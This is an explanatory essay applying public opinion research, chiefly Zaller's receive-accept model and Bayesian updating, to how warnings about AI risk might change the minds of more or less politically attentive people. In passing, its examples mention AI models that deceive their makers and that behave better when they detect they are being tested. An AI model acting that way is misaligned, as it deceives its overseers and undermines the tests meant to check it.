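# Political awareness and the persuadable middle on AI risk

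## How attention and prior leanings shape opinion on a new issue

Public opinion researchers have long studied why the same news changes some people's minds but not others'. Most explanations start with how much attention a person pays to public affairs and what they already lean toward believing. Both are relevant to opinion on AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI systems cause large-scale harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. The issue is new to public debate, and anyone who campaigns on it has to decide whom to address, so it helps to know who is likely to change their mind after hearing a warning on the evening news.

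Suppose a panel of scientists warns on that broadcast that the most capable AI systems could slip out of human control, and asks the government to require safety tests before companies release them. Nadia, who follows AI closely, will almost certainly hear and understand the warning. But she met the argument years ago, knows the usual replies and has settled on a view, so only something new is likely to shift her. Tom, who catches headlines, hears part of the item and has no reply ready. He may come away more worried, or may have forgotten it by the weekend. Irene avoids the news and misses the broadcast, though she might have found it persuasive because she knows little that would counter it.

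### The vocabulary

The best-known account of these differences is political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. His central term is political awareness, which means how much a person attends to politics and understands what they encounter. Someone who leaves a news channel on while cooking but takes in nothing has low awareness. For this reason, researchers often measure awareness with factual questions about politics. Fournier, Cutler and colleagues (2005) note in *Who Responds to Election Campaigns* that knowledge is a better predictor of who takes in the news than media use or education.

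Political awareness differs from familiarity with AI risk, which is how much a person has heard or read about that subject. A software engineer may have read about AI risk for a decade and be unable to name her senator, while a town councillor may follow politics closely and have heard little about AI risk.

A predisposition is a stable leaning, such as party loyalty or a value, that makes a person more or less likely to accept a message. Distrust of large companies and dislike of regulation could both matter for AI. Zaller (1992), in the chapter *Information, predispositions, and opinion*, called every opinion a "marriage of information and predisposition". Information gives a person a picture of the issue, and the predisposition pushes them toward a conclusion about it. He added that people in large societies depend on strangers for most of what they know about the wider world. That dependence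 is close to total for AI risk, because hardly anyone has watched a laboratory test a model for dangerous behavior.

In the chapter *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion*, Zaller (1992) takes the consideration as his unit of thought and defines it as any reason that might lead someone to decide a political issue one way or the other. "AI companies are racing each other" is a consideration, and so is "AI could find new medicines". One person can easily hold both.

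Reception means being exposed to a message and understanding it, and acceptance means then treating it as a reason for or against something. A person can accept a message without agreeing with the position it supports. Tom may accept that AI systems sometimes deceive their makers, count it as a reason for caution, and still oppose new rules because other reasons matter more to him.

### Two findings from Philip Converse

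Twenty years after publishing *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, Zaller (2012) wrote in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that the book mainly organized existing ideas. He credited the key ideas in its model to earlier studies, including two by the political scientist Philip Converse.

Converse observed in *Information Flow and the Stability of Partisan Attitudes* (1962) that voters who switch sides between elections often know less about politics than voters who don't. This is puzzling if information changes minds, because the people who take in the most information should then be the most changeable. Converse explained it by separating hearing a message from being able to resist it. Zaller (1990), in *Bringing Converse Back In*, restated the argument that moderately sophisticated voters are sometimes the easiest to persuade, because they follow a campaign closely enough to hear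 its messages but lack the sophistication to resist them. Converse was explaining a pattern that appears under certain conditions, and much of the later dispute is about which conditions.

The psychologist William McGuire proposed a similar model in the late 1960s. According to Fournier and colleagues, he argued that a trait such as self-esteem makes a person more likely to receive a message but less likely to accept it. Because these effects oppose each other, studies that look for a simple relation between the trait and persuasion can find a positive one, a negative one or none.

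Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, also cast doubt on whether many people have an opinion to change. He used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side twice in a row, compared with the 50% expected by chance. He guessed that 90% of members of Congress would have done so. The public's party loyalties were far more stable than its views on any policy.

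Answers from the first interview predicted those in the third just as well as answers from the second did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the more recent answers should have been the better predictor. Converse showed that a simple mixture would produce this result, in which some people never change their answers and the rest answer at random. (If six people in twenty never change and the other fourteen toss a coin each time, thirteen on average will give the same answer twice.) One question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, fitted the mixture almost perfectly, and the others came fairly close. He concluded that large parts of an electorate "simply do not have meaningful beliefs" even on issues that politicians have fought over for years.

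Converse thought public indifference varied by issue. He found scattered "issue publics", groups with firm views on one controversy and hardly any on the next. A person might care a great deal about race policy and have no view on foreign aid. AI may well have an issue public, and its members need not be the people who follow politics in general.

### Zaller's four axioms

Zaller combined these ideas with research on memory and reduced them to four axioms, which Magazinnik reproduces in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion* (2020), a lecture for an MIT course. The first two describe how people take in reasons, and the others how they draw on those reasons to answer a question.

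Under the reception axiom, the more a person engages with an issue, the more likely they are to encounter and understand messages about it. For example, three people might differ in how they receive a news report that an AI model behaved better when it detected that it was being tested. Nadia reads the report and understands why it worries researchers. Tom sees the headline and may think the story is about exam cheating, in which case he has encountered the message but not understood it. Irene doesn't see the report at all. Although the axiom refers to engagement with a particular issue, researchers who test it usually measure general political awareness. The two are probably closely related on an old issue such as taxation, but they may not be on AI. A study that measures only general awareness could therefore put a software engineer who follows AI but not politics in the wrong group.

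Under the resistance axiom, people resist arguments that clash with their predispositions only to the extent that they have the background information to notice the clash. For example, two people who dislike government regulation might hear a call for "independent safety checks on powerful AI". One knows that the proposal would set up a licensing agency and that politicians she opposes are sponsoring it, so she rejects the argument. The other hears only the words "safety checks" and sees no reason to object. Zaller used the term "cueing messages" for messages that convey how an argument relates to people's predispositions. They often come from party leaders.

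On a new issue, those cues may not exist yet. If neither party has taken a recognizable position on AI risk, even a highly aware partisan cannot tell whether a warning conflicts with her side's view, so her awareness makes her more likely to hear the warning but does not help her resist it. Nadia's neighbor, who follows politics avidly and has never thought about AI, could then be the easiest person on the street to persuade.

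Some scholars think Zaller overstated how much people depend on cues. *Political Values and Political Awareness*, a later critique, argues that he lacked direct measures of people's values and used their position on a liberal-conservative scale instead. The two match well only among the politically aware, so he may have missed real links between values and policy views among everyone else. The objection has some force for AI, because a person who distrusts large corporations can become suspicious of large AI companies with little or no prompting from politicians.

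According to the accessibility axiom, the more recently someone has thought about a consideration, the faster they recall it and related ideas. Someone whose chatbot sorted out her tax return this afternoon will think of AI as useful if a pollster calls that evening. If she has just read about criminals cloning a child's voice to demand a ransom, she will think of that instead.

Finally, under the response axiom, people answer survey questions by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment. When a pollster asks Tom whether the government should slow AI development, he thinks of job losses, then of machines escaping control, then of China getting ahead. Two of the three favor slowing down, so he says yes. On a day when he thinks only of China, he says no.

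### Why the same person gives different answers

The accessibility and response axioms offer another explanation for the instability that Converse found. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that most people hold conflicting considerations on most issues, and that different ones come to mind on different days. They rejected the idea that people whose answers change have no opinions. They also rejected the main alternative, that each person has one fixed "true attitude" that vague survey questions measure badly.

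Many people change their answers when a survey asks them the same question again. Interviewers for the National Election Studies, an American academic survey, questioned the same people in January and June 1980 about relations with Russia and the level of government services. Only 45 to 55 percent gave the same answer both times, and about 30 percent would have done so by chance.

Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 survey to examine what lay behind such answers. Interviewers spoke to 457 people in May and to 360 of them again in June, asking standard policy questions and having people describe the thoughts that the questions brought to mind. Between 36 and 48 percent of those who described their thoughts after answering showed some sign of conflict, depending on the issue, compared with about 75 percent of those whom interviewers made stop and think before answering.

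In Zaller and Feldman's study, a teacher said in May that the country faced a crisis in education and that government must spend more. In June the teacher wanted spending cut because government had grown too big, and never mentioned schools. The teacher showed no hesitation in either interview. This was typical. The amount of conflict a person expressed within a single interview barely predicted whether their answer would be the same a month later, and the conflict showed up only when Zaller and Feldman compared interviews. Similarly, a person who tells a pollster with conviction that AI development must slow down may say the opposite with equal conviction the next month.

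Poll answers given off the top of the head still carry information. Suppose 80 percent of the considerations in a woman's head favor stricter rules on AI and 20 percent oppose them, and she answers each poll based on the first one that comes to mind. Over the long run she will favor stricter rules four times in five, but she will contradict herself in about one pair of interviews in three. People who think more about politics can recall more considerations when asked, and an average of five is steadier than one drawn at random. The model therefore predicts that aware people will answer more consistently, and later studies that measured awareness with knowledge tests found that they do.

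Question order can produce swings just as big. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37 percent of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States, but 73 percent were willing when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. The earlier question had made people think about fairness. A poll question on AI regulation could well get different answers after a question about cancer research than after one about bioweapons.

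The 1987 evidence has weak points. The staff who classified people's remarks disagreed on 10 to 15 percent of cases. The correlation between people's stated thoughts and their answers was also about 0.70 when they gave the thoughts after answering, but only about 0.40 when they gave them before. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of that gap to errors in recording the answers, but the same gap would appear if people were justifying answers they had just given. These problems do less to undermine the example of the vacillating teacher.

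In Zaller's model, a person's attitude changes when the mix of considerations in her head changes, moving her long-run tendency from, say, 50 percent in favor to 60. One changed answer is therefore not enough to show that she has changed her mind. A video about AI risk can add a lasting consideration or briefly bring an old one to mind, and researchers cannot tell which happened from a survey question asked right after the video.

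### Who should move most?

Zaller intended the axioms as a model simple enough to test on ordinary survey data, not as a full description of the mind. In 2012 he still thought the core of the model was sound, but he conceded that his book had overstated how much political leaders shape opinion and had neglected popular feelings, such as hatred of taxes, that leaders cannot easily change. The axioms also do not determine whose opinion will change most among Nadia, Tom and Irene, because this depends on how strongly awareness affects reception and how strongly it affects acceptance. Researchers have defended three main predictions.

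One pattern is that persuasion peaks at moderate awareness. If people are more likely to receive a message but less likely to accept it as their awareness rises, the least aware miss it and the most aware reject it. People of moderate sophistication should then be the most susceptible, according to the reasoning Fournier and colleagues describe. Tom belongs to this persuadable middle, along with others who know a moderate amount and have no strong commitment.

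If everyone receives the warning, through saturation coverage or because an experimenter shows it to every participant, its effect on opinion should shrink steadily as political awareness rises. People then differ only in how readily they accept the warning, and Irene, who has the least to weigh against it, should change her opinion the most.

The remaining possibility is a nearly flat line. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, studied Canada's fierce 1988 election campaign over free trade with the United States. They found that, among opponents of closer ties who had received the parties' messages, voters of low and high awareness shifted by similar amounts. They suggested that in a heated debate, even people who don't follow politics closely can connect the messages they receive to their own values. If AI risk works that way, all three viewers would respond about equally to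 the warning once they had taken it in, and Irene would differ from Nadia mainly because she missed the broadcast.

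## The view that moderately attentive people change their minds most

Tom sees the headlines but has no settled view on AI. Many political scientists would pick him as the viewer most likely to change his mind after a warning about AI. Their reasoning predates Zaller's book and applies beyond politics, to any trait that makes people more likely to take in a message but less likely to accept it.

### One trait, two opposite effects

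McGuire set out the argument in 1968. A message has to get through several stages before it affects what someone does, and Fournier and colleagues list seven from his later work: exposure, attention, comprehension, yielding, memorizing, retrieval and activation. Most researchers compress these into two, reception and yielding, the second of which Zaller called acceptance.

A long, demanding article should most easily persuade readers of middling intelligence, who can finish it but may not notice where its evidence is weak. Almost everyone can understand a six-word slogan, so intelligence mostly affects whether people resist it, and the least intelligent should be the easiest to influence. A highly technical argument that only specialists can follow should move the most intelligent people most, because nobody else has understood it.

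McGuire's account helped explain some contradictory findings. Fournier and colleagues cite a 1955 study in which people with high self-esteem were easier to influence and a 1954 study in which they were harder to influence. They describe similar contradictions in research on priming, the effect of news coverage on which issues people weigh when they judge politicians. Some studies found stronger priming among the politically unsophisticated, others among the sophisticated, and at least one found no difference. If persuasion rises and then falls as the trait increases, a study that samples only the lower half of the range will find a rise, and one that samples only the upper half will find a fall. But this explanation can fit almost any set of results unless someone checks that the samples or the messages differed in the way it requires.

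*Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability* (Rhodes and Wood, 1992) provided a better check. This meta-analysis pooled the results of earlier experiments in which researchers had measured people's self-esteem or intelligence and then tried to influence their opinions. People with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than people with low or high self-esteem, as McGuire had predicted. Intelligence showed no such peak in the middle, and less intelligent people were easier to influence than more intelligent ones.

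Both results are compatible with a two-step process, but only the first supports the persuadable middle. The second may partly reflect the experimental setup. Researchers give everyone the same message, which removes most of the differences in exposure and leaves only differences in comprehension, so resistance affects the outcome more than it would in ordinary life. The meta-analysis shows that a middle group can be the most persuadable, but because neither trait is political awareness, it does not show whether the moderately attentive are such a group.

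According to *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985), people who can recall little about an issue are less resistant to persuasion because they struggle to analyze the arguments critically. They rely instead on rules of thumb, such as whether the source seems trustworthy. That makes them easy to persuade when the speaker looks like an expert, but they might reject a warning about AI from someone they distrust, however good its arguments were.

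There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. *Exposure to Information, Belief Integration, and Individual Responsiveness to Agenda Change* (1984) tracked how Americans responded as the news media shifted attention between issues from 1964 to 1980. People with more education and more interest in politics responded more. The article also tested a model in which involvement raises exposure and lowers receptivity, but the results were "only suggestive". Attentive people may have had little reason to resist the coverage, because making an issue prominent doesn't require anyone to switch sides.

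### Zaller's one-message model

Zaller turned the two steps into an equation for a single message that pushes opinion in one direction. Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, reproduces it:

chance of attitude change = chance of reception × chance of acceptance given reception

Acceptance "given reception" is the share of people who accept the message among those who have taken it in. If 50 people in 100 receive a warning and 30 of those 50 accept it, the chance of change is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30.

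Enns notes that Zaller, in one illustration, gave an unaware person a 0.1 chance of receiving a message and an aware person a 0.9 chance. With those chances, if both were equally likely to accept a warning they received, the aware person would be nine times as likely to change their mind. Moderately attentive people therefore change their minds most only if acceptance falls as awareness rises, and falls fast enough to outweigh the gain in reception.

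To fit the model to surveys, Zaller gave each step an S-shaped curve of the kind that statisticians call logistic, which keeps probabilities between 0 and 1. In simplified form, with W for a person's political awareness and P for how strongly their predispositions lean against the message, the curves are:

reception = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₀ + a₁W))

acceptance = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ − b₁W − b₂P))

The number a₀ represents how loud the message is. A story that leads every news program for a week has a high a₀, which raises everyone's chance of receiving it. The steepness of the first curve, a₁, is how much an extra unit of awareness helps a person receive the message. Zaller's own reception curve also has a floor, so even the least aware have some chance of hearing the news. In the second curve, b₀ is how acceptable the message is to someone with no awareness and no contrary leaning, and a credible source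 would raise it. The resistance that comes with awareness is b₁, and the resistance that comes with a hostile predisposition is b₂.

Attitude change peaks where the product of the two curves is highest. As awareness rises, reception grows at a proportional rate of a₁ times the share of people at that level who have not received the message, and acceptance falls at a proportional rate of b₁ times the share who would reject it. The peak comes where these rates are equal. If the curves are equally steep, this is the level of awareness where reception and acceptance are equally likely.

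Curves of this shape have at most one peak, which need not be in the middle. If b₁ is zero, awareness brings no resistance, so attitude change rises with awareness across the whole scale and the most aware people change most. If nearly everyone receives the message, awareness can barely increase reception, so attitude change falls as awareness rises.

### A worked example

The table shows four situations, with invented probabilities. Each cell multiplies reception by acceptance.

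| Situation | Low awareness | Middle awareness | High awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate coverage, aware people resist | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Very heavy coverage, aware people resist | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 |
| Moderate coverage, nobody has much reason to resist | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Very light coverage, aware people resist | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |

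Under moderate coverage, people in the middle group are more than three times as likely to change their minds as the least or most aware. A researcher who compared only those two groups would find a 0.09 probability of change in both and might conclude that awareness doesn't affect persuasion.

With heavier coverage, the least aware group becomes the most likely to change their minds. Their chance of receiving the message rises sevenfold, while the middle group's less than doubles because that group was already hearing a good deal. The middle group's chance of changing their minds still rises, from 0.30 to 0.54. If the groups are the same size, the share of all people who change their minds rises from 16 in 100 to 42 in 100. A campaign that could afford this much coverage would therefore do better to use it, even though the middle group would no longer change the most.

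The middle group's lead over the highly aware is also fragile. In the first row, highly aware people are nearly twice as likely as the middle group to receive the warning, so their chance of change is lower only if they are much less likely to accept it. The two groups tie when one third of the highly aware people who hear the warning accept it. If 40 percent accepted it, their chance of change would be 0.36, higher than the middle group's.

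These figures apply to people who don't yet hold the view that the message supports, so the change in a group's support between polls taken before and after a campaign also depends on how many of its members already agreed. For example, if 80 percent of the middle group already favor stricter rules on AI, a campaign that wins over 30 percent of the rest raises support by 6 points. If only 30 percent of the least aware favor stricter rules, and the same campaign wins over 9 percent of the rest, support rises by 6.3 points. The polls would show slightly more movement among the least aware, even though the middle group is much easier to persuade.

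### Elections and the Vietnam War

The model lets any of the three groups move most, depending on the conditions, so it is useful only if real cases fall into the right rows of the table. Zaller (1992) tested its less obvious implications in the chapter *Tests of the one-message model* to show that its early successes were not luck. He applied the same logic to elections elsewhere in the book and in *Bringing Converse Back In*.

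Wikisum's *Zaller*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, summarizes who was most open to influence in each of his cases. The least aware were the most susceptible in presidential campaigns, which are so intense that they reach almost everyone. Moderately aware people were the most susceptible in contested House races, swings in presidential popularity and the later years of the Vietnam War. In all three, messages were moderately intense and people had partisan reasons to reject them. The most aware were the most susceptible early in primary campaigns, when the candidates all belong to one party and party loyalty doesn't help people choose between them, and early in the Vietnam War, when they rarely encountered opposing arguments.

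House races show how this works. Suppose a Democrat lives in a district with a Republican representative. If she follows politics a little, she hears plenty about the representative's work for the district and almost nothing about the challenger, and she may well vote Republican. A Democrat who follows politics closely hears the same praise, but she knows which party it helps and has probably heard of the challenger too, so she is less likely to switch. One who ignores politics hears nothing and votes by habit.

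Zaller's best evidence comes from Vietnam. American leaders of both parties initially backed the war, and in 1964 the Senate voted 88 to 2 to authorize the use of force. Opposition then emerged among some liberal leaders, but it was much quieter than the case for the war. According to Zaller, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war between 1964 and 1966, while highly informed liberals turned against it, which he calls a crossover pattern. The pro-war message had reached both groups, but only the highly informed were attentive enough to pick up the quieter antiwar message as well.

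Private reflection explains this pattern less easily than it would explain a steadily widening gap between well-informed liberals and conservatives, who might have reasoned their own way to opposite conclusions. It is much less obvious why reflection would make moderately informed liberals more hawkish just as better-informed liberals were turning dovish. Zaller reports the same crossover in support for Gary Hart and Walter Mondale in the 1984 Democratic primaries, and among voters who defected to the party of a sitting House member. The model behind these cases includes a second, opposing message, which Zaller (1991) added in *Information, Values, and Opinion*.

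### How far to trust these cases

Fournier and colleagues point out that Zaller mostly did not measure which messages people had encountered, but inferred the effect of information from changes in the opinions of whole groups. His Vietnam model is also complicated. It includes political awareness in six terms, three on its own and three in combination with other variables. These terms overlap so heavily that their effects are hard to separate, and even in a simplified version of the model only two of the six were statistically significant.

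Zaller's method of classifying people on Vietnam has a further problem. He separated hawks from doves with questions such as whether a strong military or bargaining was the better way to keep the peace. Recent bad news from the war might have led some people to give dovish answers, so the supposed predisposition may have been partly a result of the news. But the pattern held up when he identified liberals by how warmly they rated political groups, so this problem probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

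The election evidence is weaker on whether opinion change declines among the most aware, as it must if moderately aware people are to change their minds most. Zaller acknowledged in his chapter on elections that he had found only slight evidence of such a decline caused by partisan resistance. He attributed this to awareness being a poor measure of resistance in an intense campaign. According to Fournier and colleagues, he instead measured partisan resistance, which is a bias in favor of one's own party, and inertial resistance, in which the reasons a person already holds dilute the effect of anything new.

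A small calculation illustrates inertial resistance. Tom has one reason to favor stricter rules on AI and one to oppose them, so one new reason in favor raises the favorable share of his reasons from 50 percent to about 67 percent. Nadia has ten of each, so the same new reason raises her share only to about 52 percent. She accepts the argument, but it makes little difference because she already has twenty others.

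Zaller accounted for both kinds of resistance and found that they made a difference only among well-informed people. Those with strong party ties and reasons that favored one side rejected opposing messages, while those with weak ties and reasons on both sides kept accepting them, so being well informed was not enough to make people resistant.

Fournier and colleagues built on this in a study of the 2003 provincial election in Ontario, Canada. They used a survey of 2,252 eligible voters, with interviews spread over the campaign so that they could match each day's responses to that day's advertising, news coverage, polls and debates. The Liberals gained about 10 points in the middle of the second week. The researchers measured reception by political knowledge and acceptance by ambivalence, meaning how far a person's reasons favored different parties. The campaign's effects were largely limited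 to voters who were well informed and somewhat ambivalent.

That result fits the two-step model but changes who seems persuadable. In Ontario, the voters who responded were moderately committed and among the more knowledgeable. A researcher who measured only knowledge might have missed them, because well-informed partisans who didn't respond would have lowered the average for all knowledgeable voters. Tom may be persuadable mainly because his reasons are mixed, and his moderate attention may matter only because it lets the message reach him.

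The model's flexibility makes it hard to refute. After their study of the Canadian free trade election gave the model little support, Dobrzynska and Blais noted that its predictions depend on how intense and how familiar a message is, and that neither term is precisely defined. If the least aware people moved most, a researcher can decide afterward that the message must have been intense, and if the most aware moved most, that they had no reason to resist. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the volume of coverage and people's reasons for resisting before looking at whose opinion changed, though Zaller could rarely do so with the surveys he had.

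### What Zaller kept and what he gave up

Zaller returned to the model in 2012, defending its core but narrowing its subject to how people pick up the positions of party leaders they trust. He suggested that *Nature and Origins of Ideological Opinion* would have been a better title for the book.

Surveys taken during the presidencies of George W. Bush and Barack Obama illustrate the process Zaller still defended. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the federal deficit a very important problem in 2007, when Bush was running a deficit, and less likely in 2011, when Obama was. Both times, the gap was widest among the best-informed partisans. Zaller thought individual reasoning could hardly explain such patterns across so many issues, although he conceded that surveys taken at one moment cannot rule it out.

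The deficit example shows that attentive people resist messages that clash with their party's position but readily adopt those that match it. Zaller cites research by Achen and Bartels that found this pattern on abortion too. It followed the same Americans from 1982 to 1997, as the parties moved apart on the issue. The correlation between party loyalty and views on abortion rose from 0.07 to 0.22 overall, but from 0.04 to 0.36 among the best informed. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Some people had changed their views to fit their party and others had changed party to fit their views. Either way, this sorting was strongest among the best informed, not the moderately attentive.

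Zaller also abandoned the book's "parable of Purple Land", about an imagined country where scientifically minded experts work out new policies and the parties pass them on to the public. He now thought that interest groups, activists, political intellectuals and perhaps ambitious politicians start most new partisan causes. On abortion, feminists won influence in the Democratic Party and religious conservatives in the Republican Party, and each group pushed its party to take a side for reasons that had very little to do with scientific evidence.

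This matters for AI risk because scientists and engineers have given many of the best-known warnings. The original parable suggests that expert arguments will gradually acquire party labels and spread to ordinary partisans. On Zaller's revised account, they acquire these labels when an organized group makes AI policy a condition of its support for a party's candidates. Until then, warnings lack the party labels that most often lead attentive partisans to reject them.

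Zaller accepted that engaged citizens can come up with their own arguments against messages that contradict their interests or earlier views, as psychologists had shown. But he doubted that they do this often enough in politics to include it in his model. People who work with AI may be an exception, since a programmer can compare a warning with what she sees an AI system do every day.

Zaller also questioned whether changes in opinion have political consequences. He cited Gabriel Lenz's finding that voters often adopt their party's position during a campaign and then give it little weight when they vote. He cautioned that this evidence covers a few cases over short periods. If the finding holds more widely, a campaign could shift moderately attentive people's opinions on AI regulation by several points without changing how any of them vote.

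Politicians can also respond to latent opinion, which is political scientists' term for the view that voters will hold later, once a policy has had its effects and opponents have attacked it. In 1963, President Kennedy told a journalist that he could not give up South Vietnam to the communists and still be re-elected, although polls at the time did not show that voters felt so strongly. A senator might likewise support AI safety rules because she fears what voters will think after an accident, even if they care little about the subject now.

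### When a warning about AI risk would move the middle most

A warning about AI risk resembles the first row of the table only if its coverage reaches people like Tom much more often than people like Irene. A week of newspaper stories and a few items on the evening news might do that. A report that circulates only among specialists would miss both of them, and a disaster shown on every screen in the country would reach Irene too.

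Attentive people also need a strong reason to resist, which is the hardest condition for a new issue to meet. If party loyalty doesn't give them one, they might have noticed that companies can benefit from describing their products as dangerously powerful, or they might believe that strict rules would give another country the lead. But they can use such arguments only if they have come across them. Nadia has come across them, unlike her neighbor, who follows politics avidly but is new to AI.

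In the model, the neighbor is as likely to receive a message as a highly aware person and as likely to accept it as an unaware one, so her chance of changing her mind is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, compared with 0.30 for Tom. If most people who follow politics closely are like her, the most politically aware should change their minds most when the issue is new, as they did early in the Vietnam War and at the start of primary campaigns.

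Her advantage should shrink as she learns the counterarguments or her party takes a side. If her party opposes the warning, her acceptance falls and the peak may move toward Tom. If her party endorses it, she and its other attentive supporters should accept it more readily than before, and only the other party's attentive supporters will resist. If the two groups were the same size, a poll that averaged them would show highly aware people moving only about half as far as her party's attentive supporters had, and would hide the partisan split.

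Nadia's opinion might also stay the same because the warning persuaded her years ago. A survey that measured only changes in opinion would not distinguish her from an equally attentive person who had heard the warning and rejected it. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know what each believed beforehand and what reasons each would give against the message. The idea of a persuadable middle depends on many attentive people having rejected the warning. If most attentive people are already worried about AI, Tom may still change his mind more than they do, but only because they have less room to become more worried.

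## The view that the least informed change most once a message reaches them

Irene missed the scientists' warning because she avoids the news. Suppose her sister sends her the three-minute clip and she watches it to the end. She has no settled opinion and no counterargument ready, and the clip may be most of what she has ever heard about AI risk. Some researchers would expect her to change her mind more than Tom or Nadia. On this view, surveys rarely show people like her changing their minds because so few messages reach them.

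### Why weak priors move further

The main argument for this view uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence. A person's belief before seeing the evidence is their prior. *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (Gerber and Green, 1999) applies the rule to a voter judging whether a politician is honest. The voter starts with a best guess and some uncertainty around it. News about the politician is also uncertain, only slightly if it comes from a thorough investigation but highly if it comes from a week of rumors.

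If both kinds of uncertainty follow the familiar bell curve, the voter's new best guess is an average of the old one and the news, weighted by how precise each is. (The weight is one divided by the variance, a standard measure of spread.) This gives a short formula:

shift in belief = message weight / (prior weight + message weight) × (message − prior)

Suppose Irene, Tom and Nadia all put the chance that a company will lose control of an advanced AI system at 20 percent, and the scientists put it at 70 percent. The distance between the two estimates is 50 points, and the message has a weight of 1. Irene's prior also has a weight of 1, as if she had heard one earlier report of similar quality, so she moves half the distance, or 25 points. Tom's prior has a weight of 4, so he moves a fifth of the distance, or 10 points. Nadia's has a weight of 9, so she moves a tenth of the distance, or 5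 points.

Nadia takes the panel exactly as seriously as Irene does, so she is not being stubborn. Gerber and Green compare someone like her to a manager who has heard from a dozen colleagues that an employee does poor work, and then hears from one more that he is very capable. The manager should adjust her opinion slightly, and she can reasonably suspect that the last colleague is wrong. Zaller's inertial resistance works in much the same way.

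His partisan resistance is a different process, in which the same news can push the two parties' supporters further apart. In the Bayesian model, Democrats and Republicans who are equally sure of their priors and trust the source equally move in the same direction by about the same amount. A strong prior also makes a person hard to move toward conclusions she would welcome. Researchers could therefore distinguish the two processes by giving attentive people a message that favors their own side. If they adopt it readily, they are filtering by party, as the best-informed partisans seemed to do on the federal deficit. If they hardly move, the likelier reason is how much they already know.

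Irene's advantage shrinks quickly as messages accumulate. After the clip her belief has a weight of 2, so a second warning of the same strength moves her about 8 points, while Tom moves about 7 and Nadia about 4. (The second warning has to be new evidence. If it only repeats what the same panel said, it should count for much less.)

For her to move the most, her prior must also be as far from the message as everyone else's. If films about rogue machines had already led her to put the chance at 65 percent, the scientists would move her 2.5 points, less than they would move Tom or Nadia.

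The formula covers beliefs about facts, which Gerber and Green separate from preferences. Two people might both raise their estimate of the danger to 45 percent and still disagree about slowing AI down, because one of them cares more about the medicines AI could help discover.

### Evidence from election campaigns

Broockman and Kalla tested the Bayesian idea in four survey experiments during the 2020 US presidential election, in which 113,742 people saw some of 291 political messages. Voters were easier to persuade with information about candidates they knew less about, and messages with more information were more persuasive. Some messages led partisans to abandon their party's candidate, which is hard to explain if voters respond only out of loyalty.

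These results concern how much voters knew about a particular candidate, not about politics in general. If the same is true of AI risk, familiarity with the subject, rather than with politics, makes people harder to persuade, and Nadia's politically avid neighbor would be as easy to persuade as Irene.

The 2004 presidential campaign allows a more direct comparison between aware and unaware voters. The National Annenberg Election Survey questioned the same people before and after the election, and opinions on the issues shifted most over the campaign among the least aware voters. The survey's interviewers measured awareness by rating how politically informed each person seemed. Zaller had found that a single five-point rating by an interviewer did about as well as a test of 10 to 15 factual questions.

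By contrast, priming was stronger among aware voters, whose choices came to depend more on their ideology and their views on gay marriage and the Iraq war as the campaign went on. It was weak or absent among the least aware. A campaign about AI could likewise change Irene's opinion on safety tests without affecting her vote. It might not change Nadia's opinion but could make her give it more weight when she chooses a candidate.

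The shift among the least aware probably reflects at least some real change of opinion, not just careless survey answers. Careless answers can make individuals appear to change their minds, and the least aware voters answered related questions less consistently than highly aware voters did (0.57 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect consistency). But random errors tend to cancel out across a group, and the average position of the least aware group moved in 2004. The cause is less clear, because some voters had probably adopted the views of a candidate they already liked. That counts as opinion change but does not show that an argument persuaded them.

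The 2004 result also fits the receive-accept model, which predicts that the least aware will change most in a campaign as heavily publicized as a presidential one. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the least informed change most when a message is nearly impossible to miss.

### What else makes a view hard to change

Psychologists who study attitude strength ask how certain people are of a view, how important it is to them and how much they know about it. A single number for the weight of a prior does not separate these qualities. They often occur together, but any one of them alone can protect a view from change.

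People can be certain of an attitude without knowing much about its subject. *Values and attitude certainty* defines certainty as the subjective sense that one's attitude is valid, and describes how linking an attitude to an important value can help it survive a direct attack. Irene may know nothing about how AI systems work and still be sure that government should leave businesses alone. If she connects a call for safety tests with that principle, she has a strong view about the tests.

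People can also become more certain without changing their position. In an experiment in *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, participants who saw themselves as arguing against a message were more certain of their own view afterward when the researchers had labeled the message strong than when they had labeled it weak (average ratings of 6.93 and 6.38). The labels had no detectable effect on participants' attitudes. Similarly, a poll might show no change in Nadia's position after a warning about AI, even though the warning had left her surer that she was right to reject it.

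How much people care about an issue mainly affects what they pay attention to. Visser, Holbrook and Krosnick write in *Knowledge and Attitudes* that people come to care about an issue because it touches their own interests, their values or a group they identify with. They then look for information about it and think harder about what they find. In one experiment, participants could choose what to learn about a set of political candidates. Those who cared about capital punishment asked for the candidates' positions on it more often, and how much they already knew about it made no difference.

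Knowledge can make people suspicious of a message as well as help them resist its arguments. Visser and colleagues report that people who know a lot about an issue are more likely to see balanced news coverage as biased against their side, apparently because they notice which of their own arguments it left out. How important people considered the issue had no such effect. A well-informed skeptic might therefore dismiss a fair documentary on AI risk that an equally committed but less informed skeptic would accept.

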